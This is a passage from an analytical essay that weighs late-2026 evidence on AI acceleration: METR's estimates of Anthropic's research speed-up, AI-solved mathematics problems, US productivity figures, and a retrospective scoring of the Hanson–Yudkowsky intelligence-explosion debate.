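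The acceleration at Anthropic is uncertain too. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggests the figure may be lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

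In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd raised similar doubts about an earlier jump in Anthropic's results. The company had been behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index and may have caught up, or it may have increased training compute by an unusually large amount that it couldn't repeat. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration it measured. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

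Even if the figure of 1.7 is accurate, it fits both models, because both allow AI assistance to speed up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate is higher, and Claude led far less than 26% of the work for most of the period, so either AI also sped up the work that people led or the estimate is too high. The models differ in what they predict as AI's share rises and the remaining work gets harder to automate.

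The work that agents can't do limits how much labor they save, as OpenAI's success rates of 79% on monitoring and 25% on writing code that serves models illustrate. If a project needed 100 hours of each, and agents did those shares without taking up any human time, people would still have to work 96 hours instead of 200, a 2.1-fold reduction in labor. Perfect monitoring would increase the reduction only to 2.7-fold, while raising the coding rate to 79% would increase it to 4.8-fold. The bottleneck in this example is coding ability, and better AI could remove it without new equipment.

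Research judgment may be another bottleneck of this kind. The OpenAI staff interviewed for the company's report criticized the agents' judgment and said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying ahead of AI in coming up with ideas.

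The shape of recent progress doesn't settle the matter either. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to its measures of AI ability, including a hyperbola that goes to infinity. It tested each curve by fitting it to the earlier data and predicting the next six months. On the three measures that had accelerated, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for models trained to reason at length and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. (For time horizons, the lines were straight on a logarithmic scale.)

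A single change in training methods could produce this pattern without any feedback from AI to AI research. But several accelerating curves did almost as well, and the analysis came too early to show much effect from the agents that took over research work later in the year.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the work, according to Globaia's summary of the assessment. A sharper test would be a company whose compute stayed flat while AI took over more of its research. If its progress kept speeding up, compute would look much less like a lasting limit. The leading companies have been adding compute and automating research at the same time, so their results mix the two effects.

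### Mathematics compared with medicine

If progress is limited mainly by thinking, mathematics should be among the first fields to accelerate, because it needs no laboratory. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems and mathematicians had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. The recent pace was at least 70 times the average for those 34 years.

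An older data set gives a similar baseline. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still unsolved a century after they were proposed. At that rate, mathematicians would solve about one in every 300 problems in six months. The two lists contain different problems, but that can't explain an increase as large as from a third of a problem to 32.

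In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined 372 results that OpenAI released on one day in October. Only 21% were counterexamples and most of the others were general proofs, so most of the results didn't depend on finding a lucky counterexample. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and the model produced nothing worth publishing on roughly nine out of ten, so ability was still a limit in October, even in mathematics.

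Drug discovery, Luuk's example of a field with slow tests, can't show such a jump in six months. If an AI system designed a perfect drug in June 2026, doctors would still be testing it in December. This counts against a model in which intelligence alone determines how fast every field advances. It is weaker evidence against a forecast that accepts that trials are slow today but expects AI to find faster ways to test drugs, because AI has had little time to do so.

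The surge in mathematics may also have happened because computers can check formal proofs step by step, which makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning. OpenAI provided complete proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing and checking such proofs, for 42% of its results. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi (2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who thinks the methods behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI.

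On this view, the important difference is how easily work can be checked, not whether it needs experiments. Mathematics can't separate these explanations because it is easy to check and needs no experiments. Philosophy would be a better test, since it needs no experiments either, but no program can reliably tell a good argument from a bad one. If AI transformed mathematics and programming but not philosophy, ease of checking would be the better explanation. If philosophy advanced as quickly, freedom from experiments would look more important.

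AI research lies in between. Researchers can quickly score a finished model on a benchmark, but training the model can take months and a great deal of compute. The surge in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can find new ideas much faster, but it doesn't show how many of those ideas a company could test.

A solved problem also may not affect anything outside mathematics for a long time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in October that he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) still expects mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find many uses for them, some practical.

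### Has the wider economy followed?

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Axios, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). That is about 1.1% in three months. The government had revised the figure upward partly because of business investment driven by the AI build-out. Such growth doesn't show that AI has made workers more productive, because a data center adds to output while it is being built, even if the computers are never put to good use.

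Output per hour of work is a better measure of what AI contributes. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years. At these rates, output would double in about 16 years and output per hour in about 33. In Hanson's next growth mode, the whole economy would double in three weeks to three months.

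There has been no explosive economic growth as of 2026, but we would expect that under either kind of model. New technologies often take decades to raise productivity, as electric motors did. Someone who favors a single-dimension model can also argue that growth should jump only after machines can do nearly all the thinking, because people remain the bottleneck until then.

The lack of an explosion so far is only weak evidence for the multidimensional model. Suppose someone considers the two models equally likely, and gives ordinary productivity growth in 2026 a 90% chance under the multidimensional model and a 75% chance under the single-dimension model. Seeing ordinary growth should then raise their confidence in the multidimensional model from 50% to about 55%.

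The same observation would be much stronger evidence several years after machines had overtaken people at nearly all mental work. If it then had a 60% chance under one kind of model and a 5% chance under the other, confidence in the first would rise from 50% to 92%. These percentages are invented, but forecasters can substitute their own.

Vinding uses a longer record to argue for the toolbox model. World economic growth averaged more than 5% a year in the 1960s but only about 3% in the 2010s, although computers had become far better than people at many mental tasks. He treats this as weak evidence against the cognition model. That is about right, because slower population growth explains part of the decline, and the computers of the 2010s were superhuman mainly at narrow tasks such as arithmetic and storing information, while people still did most of the thinking.

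### How earlier forecasts have done

Vinding forecast in 2022 that, under the toolbox model, machines would overtake the human abilities that matter most for economic growth "quite gradually, in many decades or even centuries", and that growth would stay close to its trend.

AI progress in mathematics and programming now looks much faster than Vinding predicted. Four years later, AI systems were solving famous open problems, and METR's time horizons had passed a full day of human work. He could still be right about other abilities, such as practical judgment. His claim about the economy has held so far, but it is a forecast about decades and only four years have passed.

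Vinding expected manufacturing and energy to remain bottlenecks even if AI surpassed every human cognitive ability, so being wrong about how fast AI would improve doesn't refute his argument about growth. But it does mean we may be able to test that argument much sooner than he expected.

Other forecasters also underestimated how fast AI would progress. Yudkowsky notes that a week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. Good made the opposite mistake when he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before 2000. Neither error helps much in choosing between the models, since either kind can produce fast or slow progress depending on its parameters.

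Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate about an intelligence explosion is more useful because they disagreed about causes. About 15 years after it began, a reviewer on LessWrong scored the predictions that now had strong evidence for or against them. The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, but thought a reasonable person could judge the result as anything from a tie to a large win for Hanson.

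Computing power was the clearest point in Hanson's favor. Yudkowsky had expected better algorithms to matter much more than hardware, but the reviewer found that modern AI came largely from applying older methods with vastly more compute. Some commenters thought this understated the role of algorithms. One argued that researchers in 2008 could have made fast progress with today's papers, even without today's chips. The effects of algorithms and hardware are hard to separate here, as they are in graphs of effective compute.

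The reviewer also favored Hanson on whether AI systems could share what they had learned. Yudkowsky had expected this to be difficult, but developers can adapt one trained network to new tasks, and can sometimes combine two related networks by averaging their internal numbers. Commenters objected that averaging usually works only when the networks began their training together. They also pointed out that developers mostly train each new model from scratch, which fits Yudkowsky's view better.

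Hanson was less accurate about how AI would acquire knowledge. He had admired Cyc, a project whose staff wrote facts into a computer by hand, and one commenter thought his outlook implied that modern machine learning could hardly work. By 2011 he conceded that Cyc might have too little knowledge or the wrong kind. The success of language models fits neither man's view well, because general methods worked better than Hanson's view suggested but needed far more human knowledge and hardware than Yudkowsky's view suggested.

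The scores depend heavily on how the reviewer interpreted the debate, because neither side made many clear predictions in roughly 700 pages. The reviewer also left out the main question, whether one AI system would get far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours. Nothing like that had happened by December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both had systems that could solve major mathematical problems, and METR was measuring Anthropic's acceleration over months. So far this is closer to what Hanson expected. But Yudkowsky gave no date for the jump and expected it at some later point in AI's development, so its absence counts only slightly against him.
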